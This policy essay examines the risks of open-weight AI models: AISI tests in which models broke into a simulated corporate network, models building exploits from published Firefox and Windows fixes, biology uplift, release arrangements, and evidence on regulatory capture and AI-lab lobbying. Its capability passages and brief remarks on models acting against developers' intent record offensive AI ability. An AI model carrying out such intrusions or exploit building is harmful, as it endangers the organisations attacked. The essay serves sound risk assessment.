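The best current evidence concerns hacking. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network AISI had built. The network had strong security controls, and AISI had not planted a weakness in it. The models started without login details and had to take control of the research department's computers. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports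 that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released about ten weeks before GPT-6 Astra, failed every time.

The test was easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that no security staff were watching the network and that AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections for technical reasons. A setup error also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards too, so the result is a fair guide to what people could do with an open-weight model of equal skill, but not to what OpenAI's customers can do.

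OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, at first to a limited set of organisations, according to The National's *OpenAI unveils world's most intelligent model Astra with cyber security in focus* (2026). If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, one that matches Astra's hacking skill should appear between early January and early April 2027. The later date is more likely because the lag was longest on simulated networks. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used a lag of four to six months and expected comparable open models during 2027.

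This projection assumes that the lag holds, and AISI warns that its measurements do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. It also assumes that a model nearly as good as Astra would do nearly as well, but Sol failed every run and Astra passed every run, so a model slightly weaker than Astra might fail every run. Finally, it assumes that some developer with a model this strong will choose to release the weights.

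AISI's simulation The Last Ones, an easier network, offers a check on the projection. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. If open-weight models lag by seven months, one should complete it by about November. If the best open-weight models of late 2026 cannot, the projected date of early April for Zero Energy is too soon.

Cost is unlikely to stop many attackers. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73 million tokens and cost $168. In AISI's earlier tests, 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. At GLM-5.2's price, 73 million tokens would cost about $34, although an open-weight model as good as Astra would probably be larger and more expensive to run.

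Haigh cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds.

### What attackers do with open models now

Attackers already use open-weight models, mostly to carry out familiar attacks faster. The NCSC has observed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers run automated security-testing software, such as Artex, with cheap open models or with access to closed models bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability.

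Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists leaked passwords, default passwords and badly configured systems among the targets. It also cites the security firm Infrawatch, which counted 8,105 machines running such software. Some presumably belong to legitimate testers.

The marginal risk here, by Kapoor and colleagues' test, comes more from the volume of attacks than from the skill behind them. An attacker who can try a thousand organisations for what it used to cost to try ten will find more that never changed a default password. It is unclear how much of the rise is due to open weights, because some of the attackers use resold closed models and others could switch to them.

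There is also evidence of interest in more ambitious attacks. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) cites a security consultant who said that, soon after Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, people on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could use it for hacking. These discussions don't show that anyone succeeded, but successful attackers would have good reason to keep quiet.

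### How long defenders have

Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, and those with access to closed models get a head start because open-weight models lag behind. In the best documented case, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks, 14 of them serious, according to Anthropic. Mozilla shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users in Firefox 148. Those fixes were already available when GLM-5.2 reached a similar level on AISI's short hacking tasks, four months after Opus 4.6 was released.

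Mythos Preview brought a much larger increase. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the change to both better models and better techniques for steering them and filtering their results, so another organisation with the same model might do less well.

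Mozilla had early access to Mythos Preview, but roughly 150 organisations joined Project Glasswing only on June 2, eight weeks after the model was announced. If an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview four to seven months after the announcement, these organisations had two to five months to find and repair flaws in their software. Organisations outside the programme had to use weaker models.

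Defenders have far less time once a fix is public, because attackers can study it to find the flaw and then attack people who haven't installed it. Anthropic tested this with Mythos Preview, which built working attacks from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes and 8 of 21 fixes to the core of Windows. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

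The lag therefore gives defenders a head start of four to seven months on undiscovered flaws, minus any time they spend waiting for access. Once a fix is published, they have only the time it takes an attacker to turn it into an exploit, which an open-weight model can already do. The NCSC now advises organisations to install fixes within hours rather than days. Mozilla ordinarily keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix to protect people who are slow to update, but this protects them less when a model can work out the flaw from the fix itself.

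The balance between attack and defence probably depends on who maintains the software. If a program has a limited number of flaws that a given model can find, a developer who searches first can remove most of them before attackers have an equivalent model. This helps browsers and other products with large security teams and automatic updates, but does little for old hospital equipment that nobody can update. The NCSC advises organisations to replace such systems or take them offline if they face the internet.

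Open weights can also help defenders, as they helped Hugging Face after its break-in, but the defenders who most need help are often the least able to run a large model.

### Biology

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of tests of more than 30 frontier systems. According to the government's December 2025 summary, models outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work they could not have done before.

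Open-weight models can probably give much of that help now. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind two 2026 models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on biology as well as hacking. That would make it at least about as capable as the closed models in the British tests.

It is much less clear how much this raises the risk of a biological attack. To measure the marginal risk, researchers would have to compare people who use a model with similar people who have only textbooks, web searches and older models. Even an attacker who could complete a laboratory exercise would still have to obtain materials, repeat difficult procedures without expert supervision and avoid discovery, and a failure at any step could end the attempt.

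Even so, the irreversibility of releasing weights is a stronger objection in biology than in hacking. Mozilla can send a fix to hundreds of millions of browsers, but nobody can update immune systems that way. Society's defences against biological threats, such as requiring companies that make DNA to order to check what customers ask for, are slower. If a published model turned out to be dangerous, those defences might take years to improve while the model stayed available.

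Biology also has the most promising technical safeguard, which is to filter dangerous information out of the training data so that the model has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to bring out. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which filtering made models far more resistant to tampering without harming their performance on unrelated tasks. The defence is incomplete, because a filtered model may still be able to use dangerous information that somebody gives it. In October 2026 AISI found that filtering worked well in open-weight protein models and removed little beyond what it targeted, but that its effects might not survive further training.

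Withholding a biological model may not be enough either if its design is public, so AISI has tested whether AI coding agents can rebuild such models from limited published information.

### Options between publication and secrecy

All of these options still require trusting somebody. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) made an early systematic comparison of them, weighing the risks and benefits of publishing models and examining other ways to achieve what people want from open source. Özcan and colleagues also reject a straight choice between open and closed, and Tse and colleagues say the relevant question is often how to release a model rather than whether to release it.

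| Arrangement | Who decides on access | Does the risk of abuse by the holder remain? |
|---|---|---|
| Structured access | Developer, or a regulator | Yes |
| Vetted access for researchers | Developer, or an independent panel | Yes, but outsiders are more likely to discover it |
| Delayed release | Developer until publication, then nobody | Yes during the delay, and again with each new model |
| Publicly funded research commons | Funder or its allocation committee | Yes at the labs, and the funder could also abuse its control |
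| Several accountable holders | Whoever appoints the holders | Less, if they are truly independent |
| Full release of weights | Nobody | Not through that model, but the developer keeps its unreleased ones |

Structured access prevents the most misuse for the least loss of ordinary benefits, because a developer can let most customers use a model while monitoring for attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using their models that are most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Structured access does nothing to reduce the concentration of power, because the developer keeps the full model and whoever sets the conditions, whether developer or regulator, can refuse anyone.

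Vetted researchers can look for hidden loyalties, check a developer's claims and warn the public. For the most thorough checks, they need the weights or equivalent access on the developer's machines. This access helps expose abuse without giving the researchers a rival source of power, because they are allowed only to study the model, not to use it for other work. A developer that chooses the researchers can exclude its critics, so an independent panel would be better placed to choose them. Handing out copies of the weights also risks a leak like that of Meta's LLaMA.

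Delayed release gives defenders time to fix flaws before everyone gets the model. In August 2026, Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, and published the weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation. Claude found 22 flaws in one browser in two weeks, but that is hardly enough time for the owners of thousands of other programs to find and repair theirs. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build attacks from Firefox fixes.

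A longer delay also gives closed labs a longer lead. By Mozilla's figures, if all open-weight developers waited another three months, closed models could handle tasks about 2.5 times as long as open-weight models can, up from about 1.7 times now. A delay fails as soon as one developer with an equally good model releases it early. Tying release to a condition, such as repairs to the most widely used software, might work better than setting a date, but someone would have to decide when defenders had done enough.

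A research commons of the kind Konwinski campaigns for would give researchers shared models and computing power they could use without a frontier lab's permission. The publicly funded Swiss model shows that the idea can work on a modest scale, but matching the frontier labs' spending on compute would be much harder. The funder would decide who got computing time and could withdraw it from researchers it disliked. If the commons published its weights, the funder could not take back models people had already downloaded, but the risks of misuse would return.

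*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends sharing the strongest models among several accountable holders. This addresses the abuse of power most directly, because any holder could expose a lab or government that misused its own model. But each additional copy gives thieves another target. Running the model in a few well-guarded data centres would reduce that risk, but whoever operated them could then cut the holders off. Holders that all depend on one government for money or chips are also much less independent than they appear.

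A developer could use several of these arrangements in turn for the same model, starting with a few accountable holders and vetted defenders, then publishing the weights once the most important repairs are finished. Someone would still have to decide when to move to the next step, a decision Z.ai made itself for GLM-5.3.

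## Regulatory capture: what theory, interviews and lobbying records show

Governments can require developers to test powerful models, publish safety plans or delay a release. Developers have a large stake in these rules and understand the technology better than most officials. Some critics accuse the frontier labs of promoting safety rules to keep competitors out, while others accuse them of using their influence to escape regulation altogether.

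### Why an industry might want regulation

The best-known account of why companies might welcome regulation is the economist George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*. He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly to benefit it. An industry can ask the state for money, limits on new competitors, measures against substitute products, or help in fixing prices. Subsidies attract new companies that want a share, so established ones usually prefer barriers to entry. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

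Stigler's trucking example shows what a rule acquired by an industry can look like. By the early 1930s railroads were losing short-distance freight to trucks, and every state limited truck weights. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. A truck wears out the road equally in both cases, so protecting the roads cannot explain the difference. Across 48 states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances, at which trucks competed poorly. Limits were also looser where the roads were better, which suggests that the public interest had some influence too.

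Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how rules that benefit particular businesses win public support. Yandle, then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, had earlier reviewed proposed regulations for the government and was surprised that some companies feared he would get rid of costly rules. He compared these companies to bootleggers, who supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they gained customers when legal sellers closed. Baptists campaigned for the same laws on moral grounds.

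In AI, the Baptists would be people who sincerely fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be companies that can afford safety tests better than their rivals can. A single lab may have both motives. Yandle's theory explains how a coalition forms, but not whether the law it supports is good, since Sunday closing laws might reduce drinking even if they make bootleggers rich.

### Capture, lobbying and accident

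Some definitions of regulatory capture are so broad that they include any successful lobbying. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who described capture as the process through which special interests affect state intervention of any kind. Wei, Ezell and colleagues use a narrower definition in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), under which the policy must go against the public interest and result from industry influence.

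Under this definition, a lab's persuading legislators to correct an unworkable clause is lobbying but not capture. A rule can also help large companies without anyone intending it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from the economist Sam Peltzman. Large manufacturers can bear the high cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs drove many smaller banks out of the market. The drug-testing rules and the bank reforms may both still be worth having.

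Groups outside the regulated industry can also capture a regulator, and capture does not require corruption. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, health-care companies, universities and the media, which could try to use an AI regulator for their own ends.

Evidence that a company profits from a rule is therefore not enough to show capture. A stronger case would include a record of industry influence on the text, such as successive drafts of a bill, and reason to think the changes hurt the public. A provision that serves a company's interests but not the law's stated purpose, as the truck limits did, would also help. So would evidence that lawmakers rejected an equally safe rule that would have cost small companies less.

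### Fixed costs and thresholds

Suppose that complying with a safety law costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales and 50% for one with $10 million. The law would barely affect the large company but might force the small one to close.

Lawmakers can prevent this by exempting companies below a certain revenue. The table applies the same illustrative cost under two thresholds that California legislators considered.

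| Annual revenue | No threshold | $100 million threshold | $500 million threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| $200 million | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0 |
| $1 billion | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |

With the higher threshold, no company pays more than 1% of its revenue. The largest labs still pay a much smaller share than a company just above the threshold, but 1% is unlikely to drive anyone out of business. The exemption also gives small companies an advantage over large ones. This fits Stigler's observation that small firms often have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the US oil import quotas of 1959, for example, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8%.

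A threshold can also depend on computing power. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall only on developers that also had over $500 million in revenue the year before, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about a seventeenth of the threshold computing power and that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about two-thirds of it, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. A compute threshold could therefore miss a leading model if its developer trained it efficiently.

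Moonshot would probably avoid most of the duties even with a larger model, because its recurring revenue in the spring of 2026 was a little over $200 million a year. Amazon, Meta and Alibaba have far too much revenue to qualify for the revenue exemption, so it protects small developers of open-weight models but not large ones.

New York's RAISE Act shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original version covered developers that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended version uses a threshold of $500 million in revenue instead. A start-up that had spent $150 million of investors' money on training but had no sales yet would have gone from covered to exempt.

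### What seventeen interviews found

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. The researchers did not approach anyone who worked at a company developing general-purpose AI. They asked each interviewee what AI regulation should achieve, then showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

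| Channel of influence | Interviews |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: shaping which problems and solutions officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture: steering research through funding and partnerships | 10 |
| Information management: withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Status: deference to executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Media capture: influencing press coverage | 7 |

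A lab can set the agenda simply by publishing a voluntary safety policy that legislators later use as a template, or by repeating that regulation would make America lose to China.

Most of the experts worried that industry would weaken regulation or prevent it. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and two of them doubted that this was happening. One said AI companies had not yet made enough money from their products to care about using regulation this way. That reason no longer holds, since the leading labs now have very large revenues to protect. The other thought compliance costs were irrelevant next to a billion-dollar training run. This still applies to companies that compete at the frontier, but not to a small company that adapts existing models.

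Most interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. The counts measure in how many interviews a channel was treated as important, not how often companies used it or whether it worked. The experts also named 14 goals for AI regulation, so they would probably have disagreed about which policies go against the public interest. At the time of the interviews, the United States, Britain and the European Union were not enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI.

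### Newer studies of influence

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture and finds 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The arguments that most often accompanied these instances were that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape, and harms the national interest. Birhane and colleagues call the situation an emergency, but say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their list also includes breaches and contentious readings of copyright, privacy and labour law. A company that breaks an existing law has not necessarily captured anyone, so the total would be smaller under Wei and colleagues' definition.

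*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found less cause for alarm in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. It examined whether companies gain control over regulators by supplying most of the technical information, a process known as information capture. For comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups did, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and legal sources.

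Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the theory of information capture. Their data do not cover private meetings, where a company could get its way without citing much in its written comment. They also counted what commenters cited without tracing its effect on the final policies. They cite research on 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

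### What the lobbying records show

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each reported record spending on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. In their filings, Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, for a total of $5.79 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the difference to accounting methods, because Nvidia used the tax code's definition of lobbying and the other two used the lobbying law's.

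AI labs' spending on lobbying has risen steeply, though the exact growth rates are less certain. Anthropic first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, when Meta spent $5.1 million, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI's spending almost doubled in a year to $2.22 million in the first half of 2026. But PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) relayed a figure of $1.8 million for the first half of 2025, which would make the rise only 23%.

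The AI specialists still spend no more on lobbying than older technology companies. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Google regularly spends over $3 million a quarter and Microsoft at least $2 million. Anthropic's lobbying in its record quarter cost about 0.02% of what the company spent on computing in the same three months, so it could spend many times more on lobbying if it expected results.

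These records show little about what the money was for, because companies disclose which bills they discussed but not which side they took. Anthropic has publicly supported several AI safety laws, though Wei and colleagues note that many companies are much less supportive of regulation in private. Infobae quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, a nonprofit that wants stronger safeguards, as saying that all the money was on the side of no regulation, which is too sweeping given Anthropic's public support. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described the lobbying as partly an effort to deter regulation and partly a request for government support, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

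OpenAI's and Anthropic's federal totals also exclude election spending and their work in the states, where legislators have written most of the new safety rules. Birhane and colleagues describe a new super PAC, a fund that can spend unlimited sums on elections, whose founders include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies, several times what the labs report spending on lobbyists in a quarter, although a pledge does not show how much the fund has spent or whether it has changed any votes.

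### Testing the charge on real proposals

If the frontier labs were using safety law to exclude competitors, we would expect them to promote rules that cost small companies more than large ones, and small companies to be the main opponents of those rules. We can check this against five proposals.

| Proposal | Proposed by | Who pays | Who is exempt | Who opposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licences, 2023 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | Developers of the most capable models | Developers below a capability threshold | Some investors and advocates of open models |
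| California's SB 53, 2025 | Senator Scott Wiener | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Smaller developers, from most duties | Chamber of Commerce and technology trade groups, unless amended |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Smaller developers and universities doing research | Technology companies |
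| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Legislators including Representative Daniel Didech | The largest developers | Smaller developers | Chamber of Progress, a trade group |
| Massachusetts Senate text, 2026 | Senator Barry Finegold | Large frontier developers | Smaller developers | OpenAI and Google |

The licensing proposal comes closest to Stigler's theory, because a licence gives a regulator direct control over entry. In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models, but said the rules should spare smaller companies and open-source work. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines industry influence in a series of six hearings that included this one. Congress never created the agency, so the episode shows at most an attempt at capture.

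Some who alleged capture had interests of their own. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of several of these accusations and cite as an example Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies and campaigns against regulating them.

Industry pressure weakened California's AI law, SB 53. The Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee first added a $100 million revenue threshold to spare smaller start-ups. In a later analysis, the committee wrote that the bill was then narrowed "to address opposition concerns". Legislators raised the threshold to $500 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

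This record is good evidence of influence, but it suggests there was no plot against small companies. The higher threshold exempted medium-sized developers, and dropping the audits benefited the largest labs. It is unclear whether the changes hurt the public. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Someone who considers companies' own safety reports worthless without an audit would call the same changes regulatory capture.

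New York followed a similar course. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that, after pressure from the technology industry, the governor signed a version with lighter requirements than the one the legislature had passed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* shows that New York and California now use the same thresholds for computing power and revenue.

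The Illinois law better supports the theory that incumbents benefit from regulation, since both OpenAI and Anthropic backed it. From 2028, it requires the largest developers to undergo an annual independent audit, according to The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026). In a news report carried by SoylentNews, an Anthropic official said the requirements mirror what leading labs already do voluntarily. The report infers that smaller firms might find such rules harder to meet. A former congressional staffer interviewed by Wei and colleagues had described this tactic, in which large companies write their existing practices into law so that competitors have to match them.

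But the law exempts small companies, so the competitors that have to match them are other large developers. The main opponent in the report, Chamber of Progress, includes Google and Apple as members. It objected that companies would have to expose sensitive systems to untested auditors.

### Two labs, two Massachusetts bills

OpenAI and Anthropic supported different versions of a Massachusetts safety law in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that Anthropic's preferred version required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, with public reports, and let the attorney general sue companies that did not comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without these provisions.

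The state Senate then passed a stricter text than either, requiring reviews at least every 120 days. Evaluators would look for risks that could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). Anthropic called the proposal the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country. OpenAI said the reviews would delay models that help defend against cyberattacks, and that all states should follow the Illinois law. The state could not use the findings to halt development, which weakens OpenAI's objection about delay, but a lab might still hold back a release until its evaluators had finished.

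At an illustrative $5 million each, three reviews a year would cost $15 million, which is 3% of revenue for a company just above a $500 million threshold and 0.03% for one with $50 billion. OpenAI and Google, Anthropic's main competitors, could easily pay, so the rule would do little to hold them back. Anthropic might gain in other ways, for example by looking more responsible than its rivals. It also sponsored MassINC Polling Group's *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), a poll of 1,264 voters published four days before the Senate vote.

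A poll timed to influence a vote is clearly agenda-setting, but its result may well be accurate. In a separate Carnegie Endowment survey, about three-quarters of Californians wanted the government to require tests of advanced models (Jefferson Public Radio, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, 2026).

Testing laws create another opening for capture, because the companies usually choose and pay the evaluators. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, has warned that such contracts can create a conflict of interest. Illinois bars developers from hiring auditors with whom they share a financial interest, but it has no system for licensing auditors or disciplining them. The evaluation groups with the most expertise often have research ties to the labs. Even under a strict law, an evaluator that depends on a few labs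 for its income has a reason to be lenient.

### Capture by keeping rules away

Companies can also capture policy by ensuring that no binding rule exists. This is less noticeable than a licence or a quota because there is no text to examine, but it was what most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared.

One way labs can shape regulation in their favor is to seek limits on their liability. Fortune (2026) reported in April that OpenAI was backing an Illinois bill that would exempt frontier developers from liability for certain catastrophes, including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. Anthropic backed an opposing bill. Such an exemption would directly benefit the largest labs, since their models are the most likely to be capable of such harm.

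Another is pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. Fakti.bg reports that AI companies have lobbied Congress to prohibit state regulation of AI, so far without success. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). New York's governor still signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois passed its audit law the following summer.

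A single national rule can be a reasonable aim. Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law in the state House, said that states should not be doing this work and that he acted only because Congress had not. The main question is whether a federal rule would replace the state protections or only remove them. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta promised at the White House to police themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", meaning no court can enforce it. The government's framework for reviewing new models was still secret in October.

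Yandle's theory also applies to this kind of campaign. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) extends it to deregulation and finds that which moral arguments succeed varies greatly between administrations. People who sincerely believe that fifty different laws would slow medical research or help China can provide the moral case for companies that only want lower costs.

The Massachusetts bill may soon provide another test. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the bill was still in a conference committee in early December and would lapse if the two chambers did not agree by January 5. If the AI provisions don't become law, OpenAI will have got what it wanted, but that alone would not prove that OpenAI was responsible. The House had passed its version 148 to 2 without them before the Senate acted, and a senior House member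 had said that lawmakers might not finish all 12 of the bills then in conference. A record of who asked the negotiators to remove the provisions, and what reasons they gave, would be better evidence.

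## The 2026 dispute over restricting open-weight models

In July 2026, officials in the Trump administration discussed restricting Chinese open-weight models. A ban would have removed the cheapest rivals of OpenAI and Anthropic from the American market, and critics accused both labs of wanting that. Within three weeks, more than 270 companies and organisations, including OpenAI, had signed a letter defending open weights, but Anthropic refused to sign it.

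### From Kimi K3 to the open letters

Parts of the administration had wanted restrictions long before Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), officials considered four of them in 2025:

- The Commerce Department could add several Chinese labs to its Entity List. American companies need a licence to export controlled goods or technology to anyone on that list.
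- The National Security Agency and the White House cyber office could publish a warning about Chinese labs.
- An executive order could let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach.
- The Commerce Department could write rules against Chinese models under its powers to protect supply chains.

Other officials blocked all four because they feared that regulation would stifle innovation. By July 2026 some of those officials had left, and K3's performance revived the idea. On July 22 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened to sanction Chinese companies and add them to the Entity List if covert distillation of American models amounted to theft (Trivium China, *US and China to clash over Chinese open models*, 2026). Two days later Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) that it seemed certain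 some Chinese companies would end up on the list.

Through the newly formed Little Tech Association, nearly 200 start-ups asked President Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick for targeted safeguards instead of a ban, according to The Standard's *Nearly 200 US startups urge Trump administration*. They argued that small developers cannot afford frontier models. CEPA quotes Suhail Doshi of the start-up Particle predicting that hundreds of companies would "instantly die". He gave no basis for the number, and many of those companies could have switched to a closed model or a weaker American one at some expense.

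Larger companies published their own letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", on July 24. It launched with 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face, and reported totals vary because companies kept joining. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the following weekend, according to Constantin's *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (2026). PPC Land dates its list of 77 signatories to July 24, but the list includes those three companies, so it must be from the weekend or later. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counted 235 on August 2, and Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) put the total above 270 on August 3.

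### The signatories' case

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) opens with open-source software, which now runs most of the internet, and argues that AI can develop in the same way. The text never mentions China or Moonshot.

The signatories argue that open weights increase competition among cloud companies, chip makers and application developers as well as among labs, which should lower prices and spread the gains from AI more widely. Market data support this claim for models, at least for ordinary work. It is doubtful for chips, since Nvidia still has more than 80% of the AI chip market after several years of open-weight releases.

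On security, they concede that developers lose control of published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after its break-in is a good example. They also argue that a few closed models would be single points of failure, and that outsiders can find and fix faults in a model they can examine, as they do with open-source software. The comparison with software is weaker, because nobody can spot a mistake in billions of weights by reading them, as a programmer can with source code. And when a developer publishes a safer version of a model, attackers can keep using the old one.

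The signatories use "sovereignty" to mean a customer's control over its own data, models and accumulated knowledge, without dependence on a single supplier. Open weights provide much of this. But the best open-weight models in July were Chinese, so an American company that built on them still relied on a Chinese lab for the next version.

The signatories asked the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, to invest in shared data and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They defended distillation as an ordinary technique and wanted targeted legal and commercial rules for unlawful copying from closed models.

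### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on July 27, the day Moonshot published K3's weights. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thought that banning American companies from using Chinese models would do nothing about the two dangers that worried him most.

One concern was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or deep repression. Whether that government published the weights would make no difference to this risk, because the most dangerous model might be one that it trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services.

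The other concern was that powerful models could be misused for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or could behave in ways their developers did not intend. Amodei thought open-weight models might well be riskier than closed ones here. But legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry out such attacks, so a rule for those businesses would not stop the attackers.

He proposed three measures instead:

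1. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling and other ways around the controls.
2. It should deter industrial-scale distillation. Anthropic bans accounts that it catches, but it often identifies them only after they have copied a great deal.
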